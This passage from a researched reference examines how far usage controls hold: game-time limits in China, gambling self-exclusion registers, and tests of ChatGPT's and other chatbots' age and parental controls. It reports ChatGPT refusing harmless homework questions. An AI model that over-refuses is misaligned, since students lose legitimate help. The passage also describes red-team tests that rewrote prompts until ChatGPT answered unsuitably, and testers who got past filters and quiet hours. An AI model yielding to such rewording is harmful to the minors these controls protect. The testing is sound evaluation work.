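Parental controls can also help without restricting anything. An alert about repeated searches for self-harm could prompt a conversation that a parent would not otherwise have known to start, and that conversation might matter more than many hours of reduced scrolling. Nobody seems to have published how often these alerts reach parents or what happens afterwards. A small study of young children in South Korea and the United States, cited by Stoilova and colleagues, found that limits worked better when the family set them together.

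### Whether low uptake or evasion loses more

A control can miss use because it was never switched on, or because the teenager got round it. Let *c* again be coverage, and let *x* be the share of covered use that continues through circumvention or displacement, so that *x* = *v* + *s*. The use that the control never reaches is 1 − *c*, and the use that escapes it is *cx*. Low coverage is the bigger loss when

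1 − *c* > *cx*, or *c* < 1/(1 + *x*).

Since *x* can't exceed 1, low coverage is always the bigger loss when *c* is below 50%. Every published uptake figure for a platform's own parental tools is far below 50%. Uptake isn't quite the same as coverage, but supervised teenagers would have to use a service several times as much as other teenagers for coverage to reach 50%.

For example, suppose supervision covers 10 of every 100 hours of use, and users evade it for half of those 10. Low uptake then accounts for 90 of the unrestrained hours, and evasion accounts for 5. Stopping all evasion would raise the number of restrained hours from 5 to 10, and doubling uptake would do the same if the new families responded like the existing ones.

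The results might not carry over to other families, since those who volunteer may have more compliant children. Some parents who decline may also have judged correctly that their child doesn't need supervision. The calculation also assumes that the feature works, and the 2025 tests give good reason to check that before persuading more parents to rely on it.

When settings are on by default, evasion is likely to become a bigger problem than missing coverage. If a default covers 90 of every 100 hours of use it is meant to prevent, and teenagers get around it for half of those 90, evasion accounts for 45 hours and missing coverage for 10. False ages, second accounts and reminders that a teenager can dismiss then matter much more than persuading parents to sign up.

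## Game time limits and gambling self-exclusion tied to a verified identity

People can get around many of the controls described so far by giving a false age or opening a second account. Both are harder when a service has to check each account against a real identity. China requires such checks to limit children's time in online games, and several countries use them to enforce gambling bans that people request for themselves. Under China's limits, children report playing much less, but play records, which can't separate children from adults, show no fall in heavy play. Surveys of people who excluded themselves from gambling find that between about a quarter and two-thirds gambled anyway, often in places the ban didn't cover.

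### How China limits children's play

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021 it has allowed them only one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. In a week without holidays, the change cut the legal maximum from ten and a half hours to three.

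Game companies must verify each player's identity, record the player's age and enforce the time limits. Parents don't have to switch anything on, and a false birth date should not get a child more time. But the check only identifies the account's owner, so a child who uses an adult's account, whether borrowed from a relative or rented from a stranger, is treated as an adult.

### Seven billion hours of play

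In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect of the 2019 rule in records from Unity Technologies, which makes software for building games and tracking playing time. The records cover 7 billion hours of play in China, across more than a million games, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

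After the rule, the share of player profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. The odds rose by 14%, far less than the doubling that the researchers had set as the smallest change of practical importance. Heavy play rose more in several countries without the rule, including Belgium and Poland, so the increase is not evidence that the policy backfired. Among 10,000 profiles that were active every week, heavy play was no less likely after the rule. A similar comparison around the stricter 2021 rule also found no fall in heavy play.

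The main weakness, which Zendle and colleagues acknowledge, is that the records don't include ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors were the same share of heavy players in Unity's records, and every one of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Rates in other countries, which had no such rule, changed by more than that over the same weeks, so the study could have missed the effect even if the rule had stopped all heavy play by minors.

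Tencent's figure may be too low, because it dates from after the 2019 rule and presumably leaves out children using adults' accounts. Still, the rule could have halved heavy play only if minors accounted for at least half of it. Zendle and colleagues consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation for their result. The records are evidence against a large fall in heavy play overall, but they provide little evidence about children.

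Unity's customers also include many small developers. They may be less likely to check identities than Tencent, which says it complies. If children left Tencent's games for smaller ones that didn't check, as Pornhub's users moved to XVideos, Unity's records could show more play even if children's total play fell. The records also contain 2.4 billion profiles, more than China's population, so some people must have several. Someone who splits a long day of play among several profiles might not count as a heavy player.

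Nobody has measured how much play moved to adults' accounts. Zendle and colleagues call this a known loophole and suggest that it could have hidden a fall in play on children's own accounts. They found that new installations fell slightly after the rule, from about 127 million to 119 million a week. That is some evidence against children opening large numbers of new accounts, but they could still have borrowed existing ones.

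### What young players report

The 2021 rule appears more effective in children's own reports. *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reported on 2,715 young people with an average age of about 11. About 94% said they complied with the rule, and average gaming time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. The paper replied to critics who had objected that the team's earlier work covered only heavy gamers and ignored the 2019 rule.

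These two results are hard to reconcile. An average of 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, well above the three hours of online play the rule normally allows. Zhou and colleagues note that the total may include offline games, which could explain the difference. If it doesn't, many of the children who said they followed the rule broke it. Children may also be reluctant to admit breaking a national rule, so the 94% figure is probably too high.

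Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, that rural adolescents spent less time gaming after both the 2019 and 2021 rules. They noted that minors tend to turn to short videos instead. That switch would do little to help a parent worried about time spent on a phone, even if the child fully obeyed the gaming rule.

South Korea tried a narrower limit. From 2011 to 2021 it barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. by cutting off their connection, according to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*. An analysis of players' own reports, cited by Zendle and colleagues, suggested that the ban did not reduce playing time. But total playing time is a poor test of a night-time ban, which could improve sleep just by moving play to earlier in the evening.

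### How a gambling register works

Someone who wants to stop gambling can ask one company to close their account, but can then open an account with another. A national self-exclusion register applies a single request to every licensed company it covers.

| Register | Started | What it covers | Length of exclusion | People currently excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelpaus (Sweden) | January 2019 | Most licensed gambling, online and in person | 1, 3 or 6 months, or at least 12 months | 134,484 (2025) |
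| Gamstop (Britain) | 2018 | Licensed online gambling | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | 614,738 (July 2026) |
| BetStop (Australia) | August 2023 | Licensed online and phone betting | 3 months to life | 40,160 (June 2026) |

The numbers of people come from the annual report of Sweden's gambling regulator (Spelinspektionen, *Årsredovisning 2025*), Gamstop (2026), and the Australian regulator's statistics on the register it oversees (ACMA, *BetStop*).

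Swedes sign up to Spelpaus, the national gambling self-exclusion register, with an official electronic identity, and licensed sites check the register whenever someone tries to enter. Håkansson and Henzel (2020), in *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*, studied who had joined in its first nine months. In a web panel of 1,940 people, 4% had excluded themselves, compared with about 0.5% of Swedish adults, so the survey evidently attracted people who gambled more than average. Even among the 101 panel members with gambling problems, only 13 had joined.

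Low awareness may partly explain the low uptake. In Australia, only about a third of people who had bet in the past year knew that BetStop existed, according to *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025).

### How many excluded people gamble anyway

*Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) surveyed a Swedish web panel in May 2020 on whether people gambled while excluded, which Håkansson and Henzel did not ask. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed a similar panel two years later. *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling* (Håkansson and Åkesson, 2022) used patient records from a treatment clinic. Spelinspektionen (2023) ran its own survey. For Britain, Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*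 reported the results of a Gamstop survey.

| Source | Who was in the sample | Number who had self-excluded | Share who gambled anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | Frequent online gamblers | 65 | 38% |
| Håkansson and Komzia | People who had gambled in the past year | 135 | 49% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | Patients with gambling disorder | 60 | 68% |
| Spelinspektionen | Visitors to helpline, agency and support-group websites | 607 | 41% |
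| Gamstop survey | Gamstop users, a few with expired exclusions | 1,703 | 28% |

Differences in recruitment probably explain much of the variation. The first two surveys accepted only people who had gambled in the past year, and the first required at least ten occasions online. Anyone who had joined Spelpaus and then stopped gambling for a full year could not take part, which makes the register look less effective than it is. The clinic's patients were seeking treatment, so they probably included few people for whom self-exclusion had been enough. Gamstop's survey may have the opposite bias if satisfied users were more willing to answer.

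Spelinspektionen's survey probably over-represents people with serious problems too, because some respondents were recruited through support services. Among respondents who showed signs of a gambling problem, 53% had gambled while excluded. In the report's summary, the share for the whole sample is just under half, which fits the report's figures for separate groups better than 41% does.

Self-exclusion didn't cover some of this gambling. Nine of the 25 people who gambled anyway in the 2020 survey had bought lottery tickets in shops, which Spelpaus doesn't cover. In the Gamstop survey, 300 of the 471 people who still gambled did so in person, and 200, or 12% of all respondents, used unlicensed sites. *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* (Tjernberg, Helgesson and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 38% and 49% as shares of people who used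 unlicensed operators, but both figures include other kinds of gambling.

Two other British figures, contrasted in a Gamstop newsletter, can both be true because they describe different groups. In an Ipsos evaluation, 8% of more than 4,600 Gamstop users said they had used unlicensed sites. A study by the organisation Deal Me Out surveyed 100 people who had experienced gambling addiction and used unlicensed sites, and 67% were using those sites to get round Gamstop. If 8% of the people now on Gamstop's register used unlicensed sites, that would be about 49,000 people, who could still make up a large share of those sites' customers.

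### Borrowed identities and unlicensed sites

The Swedish clinic's records show most clearly where excluded people went. Of the 41 patients who gambled despite their exclusion, 28 used unlicensed websites, and nine used somebody else's identity or gambled at unlicensed venues. The records didn't specify a route for the other four. Among the cases with a known route, using an unlicensed site was at least three times as common as borrowing an identity. The numbers are small, but they suggest that when identity checks are strong, the main remaining problem is people moving to unlicensed gambling.

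In *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), Sweden's gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, counted 2,186 unlicensed sites but estimated that licensed companies still took 84% of the money in the competitive part of the market. SBC News (2026) reports that licensed sites received 95% of web visits for sports betting but only 68% for online casinos. These traffic figures leave out licensed companies' apps, so they probably understate the licensed share.

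The weaker figure for casinos matters because excluded people return to casino games more often than to any other kind of gambling. In the 2022 panel survey, 40 of the 65 people who had gambled while excluded had played at online casinos. (That is 62%, although the paper gives 82%.) A better identity check at licensed sites wouldn't stop excluded people from gambling at unlicensed ones, which don't check the register. Some people in Spelinspektionen's 2023 survey asked for a way to block gambling payments through their banks, which could work wherever the site was based.

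Another weakness of BetStop is that a betting company may not recognise an excluded customer whose details don't match those on the register. If the customer gave different details on purpose, this is circumvention, but an accidental mismatch is closer to non-enforcement. Eccles found that the extent of the problem was unclear and that it rarely came up in complaints.

Asking for more information at registration would improve the matching, but could put people off when they need help. In Sweden, 41% of 5,503 people who answered a question as they joined Spelpaus had made the decision within a day. A slower process might deter some of them, and Eccles reports that BetStop's users valued quick registration.

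### What people gain when they ask for a control

People who join a self-exclusion register agree to the control, unlike most of the children and teenagers discussed so far. But someone who signs up after a heavy loss may want to gamble again a week later, so Spelpaus doesn't let people cancel early. Instagram's supervision was weaker in this respect at its launch, when the teenager could end it at any time.

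Several of the 15 people Tjernberg and colleagues interviewed valued this firmness. One man said he could relax because he had handed over control and could do nothing about it. Others described having more money and regaining their families' trust. Six of the 15 had still gambled on overseas sites while excluded, and one woman said the register gave "a little bit of a false sense of security". The researchers recruited through social media advertisements, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

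Larger surveys also report benefits. The Ipsos evaluation of Gamstop found that three-quarters of users no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*. An earlier evaluation of more than 3,300 users found that 82% had stopped gambling or cut down, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP nets ‘best outcomes’ in independent evaluation of self-exclusion* (2021). In Australia, only 2% of people on BetStop end their exclusion early, according to Shepparton News.

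These results probably overstate what the registers achieve, because people tend to join when their gambling is at its worst and some would have cut down anyway. But the share who gambled while excluded can also make a register look too weak, because someone who lapsed once counts the same as someone who gambled every night. None of these surveys measured how much people gambled or lost before and during exclusion.

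### A register compared with a control on one account

A national register closes two routes that remain open when a control applies to only one account.

| How a person might continue | Control on one account | National register |
|---|---|---|
| Another account with the same company | Open unless the company links the accounts | Closed if the company identifies the person correctly |
| An account with another licensed company | Open | Closed if the company identifies the person correctly |
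| Somebody else's identity | Open | Open |
| An unlicensed site | Open | Open |
| Gambling that the register doesn't cover | Open | Open |

During the pandemic, Sweden required each gambling company to stop customers who reached a set limit with that company. Håkansson and Åkesson cite a survey which found that people with moderate or serious gambling problems commonly went on to gamble with other companies. A limit shared across all licensed companies would have stopped them from switching between those companies, though some might then have moved to unlicensed sites.

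Direct evidence that registers reduce the number of people who gamble is weaker. Håkansson and Widinghoff cite a review of older schemes at physical casinos, in which 8% to 55% of excluded people had returned to a casino they were excluded from, and 12% to 75% had gambled elsewhere. The 38% and 49% from the Swedish panels fall within the range for gambling elsewhere. The samples are too different to show whether the register did better, and physical casinos are harder to replace than websites.

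A register may also push the most determined gamblers towards unlicensed online sites, which may follow no rules on safer gambling. Gamblers with a control on only one account can move to another licensed company, which has to follow such rules, but a register closes every licensed company to them.

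## Tests of age and parental controls on AI chatbots

Makers of AI chatbots attach age and parental controls to individual accounts, with no equivalent of a national gambling register. They usually know users' ages only from what users typed or how they use the account. Testers have examined OpenAI's ChatGPT more closely than its rivals. They found that it generally refused the most dangerous requests from teenage accounts, but its alerts to parents often came late or not at all. Accounts registered to adults kept their adult settings throughout a seven-day test, even though testers sometimes said they were 13.

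### How ChatGPT's controls work

In the summer of 2025 ChatGPT checked neither a user's age nor a parent's consent, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. That September OpenAI began letting parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other, who has to accept. A linked parent can change settings but can't read conversations. Either one can end the link at any time, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

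At launch, teenagers got the extra content protections when their account was linked to a parent's, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), so most of the benefit depended on a parent acting. Those protections are now on by default, though parents must still opt in to the parental tools. Under *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18, automatically gets a teenage version of the service.

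| Control | Teenager with no linked parent | Teenager with a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | On, and the teenager can't turn it off | On, but the parent may be able to turn it off |
| Safety alerts to a parent | None | On |
| Quiet hours, which block ChatGPT at set times | Off unless the teenager sets them | Off until the parent sets them |
| Study hours, which start new chats in a tutoring mode | Off unless the teenager sets them | Off until the parent sets them |

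Voice mode, image generation and the use of conversations to train OpenAI's models stay on for linked accounts until a parent turns them off.

OpenAI's alerts to parents start when software flags a conversation. For self-harm and disordered eating, trained reviewers then decide whether the concern is serious enough to tell the parent. OpenAI also alerts parents if it permanently closes a teenager's account over violent conversations, and it is gradually adding alerts for temporary suspensions. Alerts give the type of concern but no transcript. Those about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's tools for carrying out tasks and writing code.

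### Age prediction and its errors

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system infers age from signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). An adult misclassified as a teenager can restore the adult version by giving a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

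Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can keep using it with the teenage protections if they don't want to prove their age, so they lose some features but not the whole service. This is a milder penalty than at a pornography site, where an adult who won't show identification can't get in at all.

The only published error rate comes from a leak. About 12% of minors were being classified as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, which put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. Together, these figures imply that about 12 million minors had adult settings. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* takes the 12% figure from the same Journal report, so it isn't independent confirmation. The figure emerged from a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic content, which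 OpenAI has postponed indefinitely. ChatGPT's age classification may have improved since then.

The only evidence of errors in the other direction comes from complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version but didn't estimate how many. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either error rate. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, made the same complaint in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

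The missing rate, the share of adults misclassified as minors, matters because adults greatly outnumber minors on ChatGPT. Suppose that the service has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them under 18, and that the system correctly identifies 88 million of those minors. If it also misclassified 5% of the 900 million adults, 45 million adults would be in the teenage version, about a third of everyone there. The 5% is invented, and nobody outside the company knows the real rate. OpenAI could reduce the number of misclassified adults by requiring stronger evidence before it restricts an account, but it would then miss more teenagers.

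A wrong age prediction can also remove the controls a parent has set up. When OpenAI decides that a linked teenager has turned 18, it removes the parental controls, stops the alerts and notifies the parent. If the teenager is really 16, the parent can't correct the mistake, because only the account holder can complete the age check. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* tells parents to talk to the teenager, who may not want to complete the check if the mistake has lifted limits such as quiet hours.

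### Character.AI, Google and Meta

Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2025, facing several lawsuits over harm to children, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-assurance system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reports that Character.AI had separately restricted romantic and mature conversations with teenagers.

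Character.AI's under-18 ban applies without a parent switching it on, so low uptake by parents is not a problem, but the company has to know which users are under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would find out.

Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, announced in 2025 that it was testing age estimation in the United States, using signals such as search history, YouTube viewing and the age of the account. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* describes age prediction as ChatGPT's first line of defence, unlike on platforms that have other barriers, such as card checks. Google may have an advantage where it holds years of a person's searches and viewing, since a new chatbot account provides little data for estimating age.

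Meta's protections are likely to change soon. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered the company to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those for AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. None of these three companies appears to have published how many families use its chatbot controls or how often its age estimates are wrong.

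Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenage accounts with the available protections switched on. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they missed warning signs of other conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis. The report mainly tested the models' answers, so it doesn't show which company's account controls are hardest to get round. It suggests that a teenager who left ChatGPT for one of its main rivals in late 2025 would not have been much safer.

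### The first tests of ChatGPT's controls

In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, published one of the earliest tests, Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*. The test used a simulated teenage account and found delayed enforcement and problems with age assurance, risky content and in-chat purchases. The testers concluded that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026).

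"Optional" described how the controls were designed, and OpenAI has largely changed that for content protections. The inconsistent blocking shows that harmful material could get through, but a simulated account can't show how often it reaches real teenagers.

Common Sense Media tested the alerts that autumn and found that they often arrived more than 24 hours after a conversation about suicide or self-harm. Torney told Engadget that some took more than 48 hours and others never came, even though the testers had been explicit.

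In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin ran a more systematic test covering seven kinds of harm. They had one AI model write questions in a child's voice, then used software to rewrite each question until ChatGPT gave an unsuitable answer or 15 rewrites had failed. People then typed the questions into a child's account while the team watched the linked parent's inbox.

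The parent received no alerts about fraud, hate speech, malware or invasions of privacy, and only sometimes received alerts about physical harm, pornography and health. In the four categories with no alerts, ChatGPT almost always refused or gave a safe answer, so a parent would mostly have missed the child's attempts rather than harmful replies.

OpenAI never promised alerts about fraud or malware. At launch it described alerts only for signs of self-harm. The missing alerts, which Ersoz and colleagues call a gap between policy and product, are therefore more a sign of the feature's narrow scope than of a malfunction. The occasional alerts about pornography are harder to explain, because OpenAI doesn't list it as a trigger.

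The team also found that ChatGPT often refused harmless homework questions, such as ones about anatomy or historical texts that contain slurs. Parents received no notice of these refusals. Excessive blocking could also weaken the control by giving teenagers with no interest in harmful material a reason to look for an unrestricted account.

An AI model wrote the questions, and real children may not write the same way. ChatGPT first rated whether its own answers were suitable, and people then checked every answer it rated harmful and a tenth of those it rated suitable. The researchers also acknowledge that email problems could explain some missing alerts.

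AirDroid, which sells parental control software, reported much faster alerts in its June 2026 tests, with conversations about self-harm triggering them within two minutes. The content filter also mostly worked, although testers got past it by slightly changing how they framed one request. The results show that alerts can arrive quickly, but not how reliably they do.

### The largest test and OpenAI's objections

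The largest test came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media. For its report *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half before the teenage version launched in August and half after. They rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent. They then discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parents received an alert.

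Four alerts did arrive during the Institute's broader testing, on accounts that testers had used for weeks.

| Account | Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need crisis help | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August launch | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first such prompt |
| After the launch | 251 | 2 | Both within an hour of testing on that topic |

One alert could reasonably cover a long series of prompts, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI failed to send hundreds of alerts. But OpenAI did not follow either of the later alerts with another, even as the conversations continued, and neither alert showed when the conversation had taken place. A parent who read one the next morning could not tell whether the danger was recent.

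OpenAI disputes the test on new accounts, saying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and later added this to its help pages. The Institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but it stood by its conclusion.

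Only the accounts linked for more than three hours matter here, and the Institute doesn't say how many there were. If all the accounts, say 13, had been linked that long, getting no alerts would be good evidence that fewer than about one in five such conversations triggers one. If only four had been, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about one in two. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the finding considerably but doesn't refute it.

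The Institute also concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious any one conversation is. That may be right, but its accounts with a long history had also been linked for a long time, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. Linking a batch of new accounts, waiting a day and then starting the same conversations would be easy and would settle much of the question.

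Common Sense Media is campaigning to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the protections improve, but it receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls.

### Adult accounts, study hours and quiet hours

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested what happens when a teenager registers as an adult. Testers posing as young adolescents used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They discussed puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts into the teenage version or asked any of the testers to verify their age.

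OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. The test lasted only one week, so it can't show that the system would eventually have failed. OpenAI says it applies some extra content protections while it decides, though weaker ones than teenagers normally get. Even so, a teenager with a false birth date may have a week or two without the full protections, and the leaked 12% suggests that many remain undetected after that.

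Parents might also wrongly assume that a chatbot's protections for minors are on because it addresses their child as a 13-year-old. Those protections depend on how the account is classified, which is separate from the model's replies.

Testers could easily leave study hours from within a chat and return to ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI says it intentionally designed the feature as a flexible default after consulting teenagers and education experts, and its help page says that teenagers can still use ChatGPT normally. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what parents expect the feature to do.

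A new reminder that steers teenagers towards the tutoring mode also did not stop ChatGPT from completing assignments. The reminder appeared in 91% of the runs in which the tutoring mode was off, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. Teenagers in a hurry can dismiss the reminder, as they can the daily time reminders on social media.

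Quiet hours, which shut the app down during a scheduled period, were harder to bypass. Testers found no way around them within ChatGPT, but they did find one through the device that would require no technical skill.

### What OpenAI has fixed

Several of the early findings no longer describe the product, so it matters when each test took place.

| Fault | Who reported it | What has happened since |
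|---|---|---|
| Content protections were optional | Family Online Safety Institute, November 2025 | Now automatic for accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors |
| Alerts took a day or more | Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | OpenAI now aims for an hour, and both alerts after the August launch met that target |
| No alerts about fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy | Ersoz and colleagues, January 2026 | Still not among OpenAI's listed triggers |
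| Adult-registered accounts kept adult settings | Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | OpenAI says prediction can take two weeks |
| Teenagers could leave study hours | Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | OpenAI says this is intended |
| Quiet hours had a way round | Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | The Institute has asked OpenAI to close it |

OpenAI also announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026, but they didn't start until 10 September. For those three weeks, parents who had read the announcement could have believed the alerts were already running.

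The move to automatic protections is probably the most important change, because it reaches teenagers whose parents never open the settings. It also makes age prediction more important. In 2025, a teenager with a false birth date could still get the protections if a parent linked the accounts. Now, if the accounts aren't linked, whether a teenager gets the protections depends on the stated age or the prediction.

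### Use that the controls don't reach

Some gaps would remain even if every feature worked as described. The simplest, which Malwarebytes points out, is an account with no linked parent. The teenager may still get the default protections, but nobody receives an alert. Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* adds that teenagers can get around the controls by opening a new account or using ChatGPT without logging in. These points come from experts who know the product, and no one has measured how many teenagers use either workaround.

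OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager ends the link between their accounts, which at least prompts a conversation. The parent gets no notice if the teenager leaves the link in place and chats elsewhere, and may be reassured by the silence.

Controls on ChatGPT also leave a large gap because they don't cover other chatbots. The Institute's 2026 survey found that 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots and that 40% mentioned ChatGPT. If everyone who mentioned ChatGPT had used it, about four in ten young chatbot users named only other services or none, and even perfect controls on ChatGPT might not have covered any of their use. These figures don't show how many of those who mentioned ChatGPT also use other chatbots. That number would be more useful for estimating displacement, because a teenager who already uses Gemini or Meta AI doesn't have to look for a substitute.

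Engadget asked OpenAI what it would do if it flagged conversations about eating disorders on an account that wasn't linked to a parent's. OpenAI replied that alerts currently go only to linked parents and didn't say what else it might do.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the share of teenage ChatGPT users whose accounts are linked to a parent's. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Its evidence comes mainly from social media, where published uptake on three large platforms was below 10%. Uptake on ChatGPT could be higher because lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have drawn attention to the risks. If 10% of teenagers had linked accounts, even flawless alerts to parents would miss nine in ten teenagers in crisis, unless the families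 most at risk were also the most likely to link.

Like the tests of Instagram's features, these tests show that the controls can be bypassed, but not how many teenagers do so. OpenAI could estimate much of this from its own records by counting the accounts linked to a parent, the links later ended, and the accounts later reclassified by age prediction.

### Where Character.AI's younger users went

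Nobody seems to have tracked the same teenagers before and after Character.AI's ban to see whether they moved elsewhere. The ban could have served as a natural experiment, since it shut one age group out of a service with millions of users on a known date. Without such a study, the evidence is limited to developers' claims and scattered observations.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed the ban. Reddit threads filled with teenagers asking for alternatives, and small companies went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said its users came "almost immediately" from Character.AI communities and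 that it had 100,000 in total.

These accounts are good evidence that some users moved, but they give little indication of how many minors did. Luong collected no ages, and adults have left Character.AI too. The Bureau doesn't date OpenCharacter's growth, so some of it may have come before the ban. Another site, Seewa AI, had only about 400 users. Teenagers who stopped chatting had no reason to post on Reddit, so the threads would look much the same whether most teenagers had moved or only a small minority had.

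Some young people may have kept using Character.AI despite the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, describes signing up with a false age as easy. It says that, anecdotally, young people still get in, and points to the characters and conversations they share on TikTok. Some of those posts could predate the ban or come from young adults.

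Chatbot users can probably switch services more easily than social media users. A teenager who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay. Character.AI has group chats with other people, as eSafety notes, but it mainly offers conversation with invented characters, which other services offer too. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) found that some people with AI companions had begun "porting" them to other services after OpenAI's GPT-5 update brought tighter guardrails. They saw a companion as a set of traits that didn't belong to any one platform. The move wasn't seamless, because each service's model has its own personality. The study also concerns people reacting to a changed product, not minors whom a service had shut out.

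The substitutes may well be worse than Character.AI. Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed asked users only to tick a box to prove their age, and some offered characters built around self-harm or incest. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but its developer could read all of them. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models whose safety training had been removed. Character.AI also had serious problems, as the lawsuits allege, so the difference is hard to quantify.

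Under the break-even condition from the start of this reference, the ban's effect on total harm depends heavily on the missing figures. If twice as many hours moved to other sites as stopped, the ban would increase total harm if an hour on those sites was more than 1.5 times as harmful as an hour on Character.AI. If twice as many hours stopped as moved, the threshold would be three times as harmful.

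## Relying on account controls for AI safety: what carries over

Restrictions on websites and social media have mostly reduced use by a modest amount. In American states with age verification laws for adult sites, time spent on those sites fell by about a tenth. An AI company can expect a similar result from account controls only if its situation is similar in how much users want what is restricted, how easily they can get another account, how close the substitutes are and how the harm comes about. The comparison works fairly well for teenagers' everyday use of chatbots, but much less well for an adult who wants help with a cyberattack.

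### Motive and the value of a new account

ChatGPT's teenage version may hold better than age checks on pornography sites have, because most teenagers have less reason to evade it. An age check blocks everything the visitor came for, while ChatGPT's teenage version still answers most questions, so a teenager who wants help with biology loses little by staying in it. Teenagers have more reason to evade restrictions that remove what they want, such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat or a tutoring mode that won't write an essay due the next morning.

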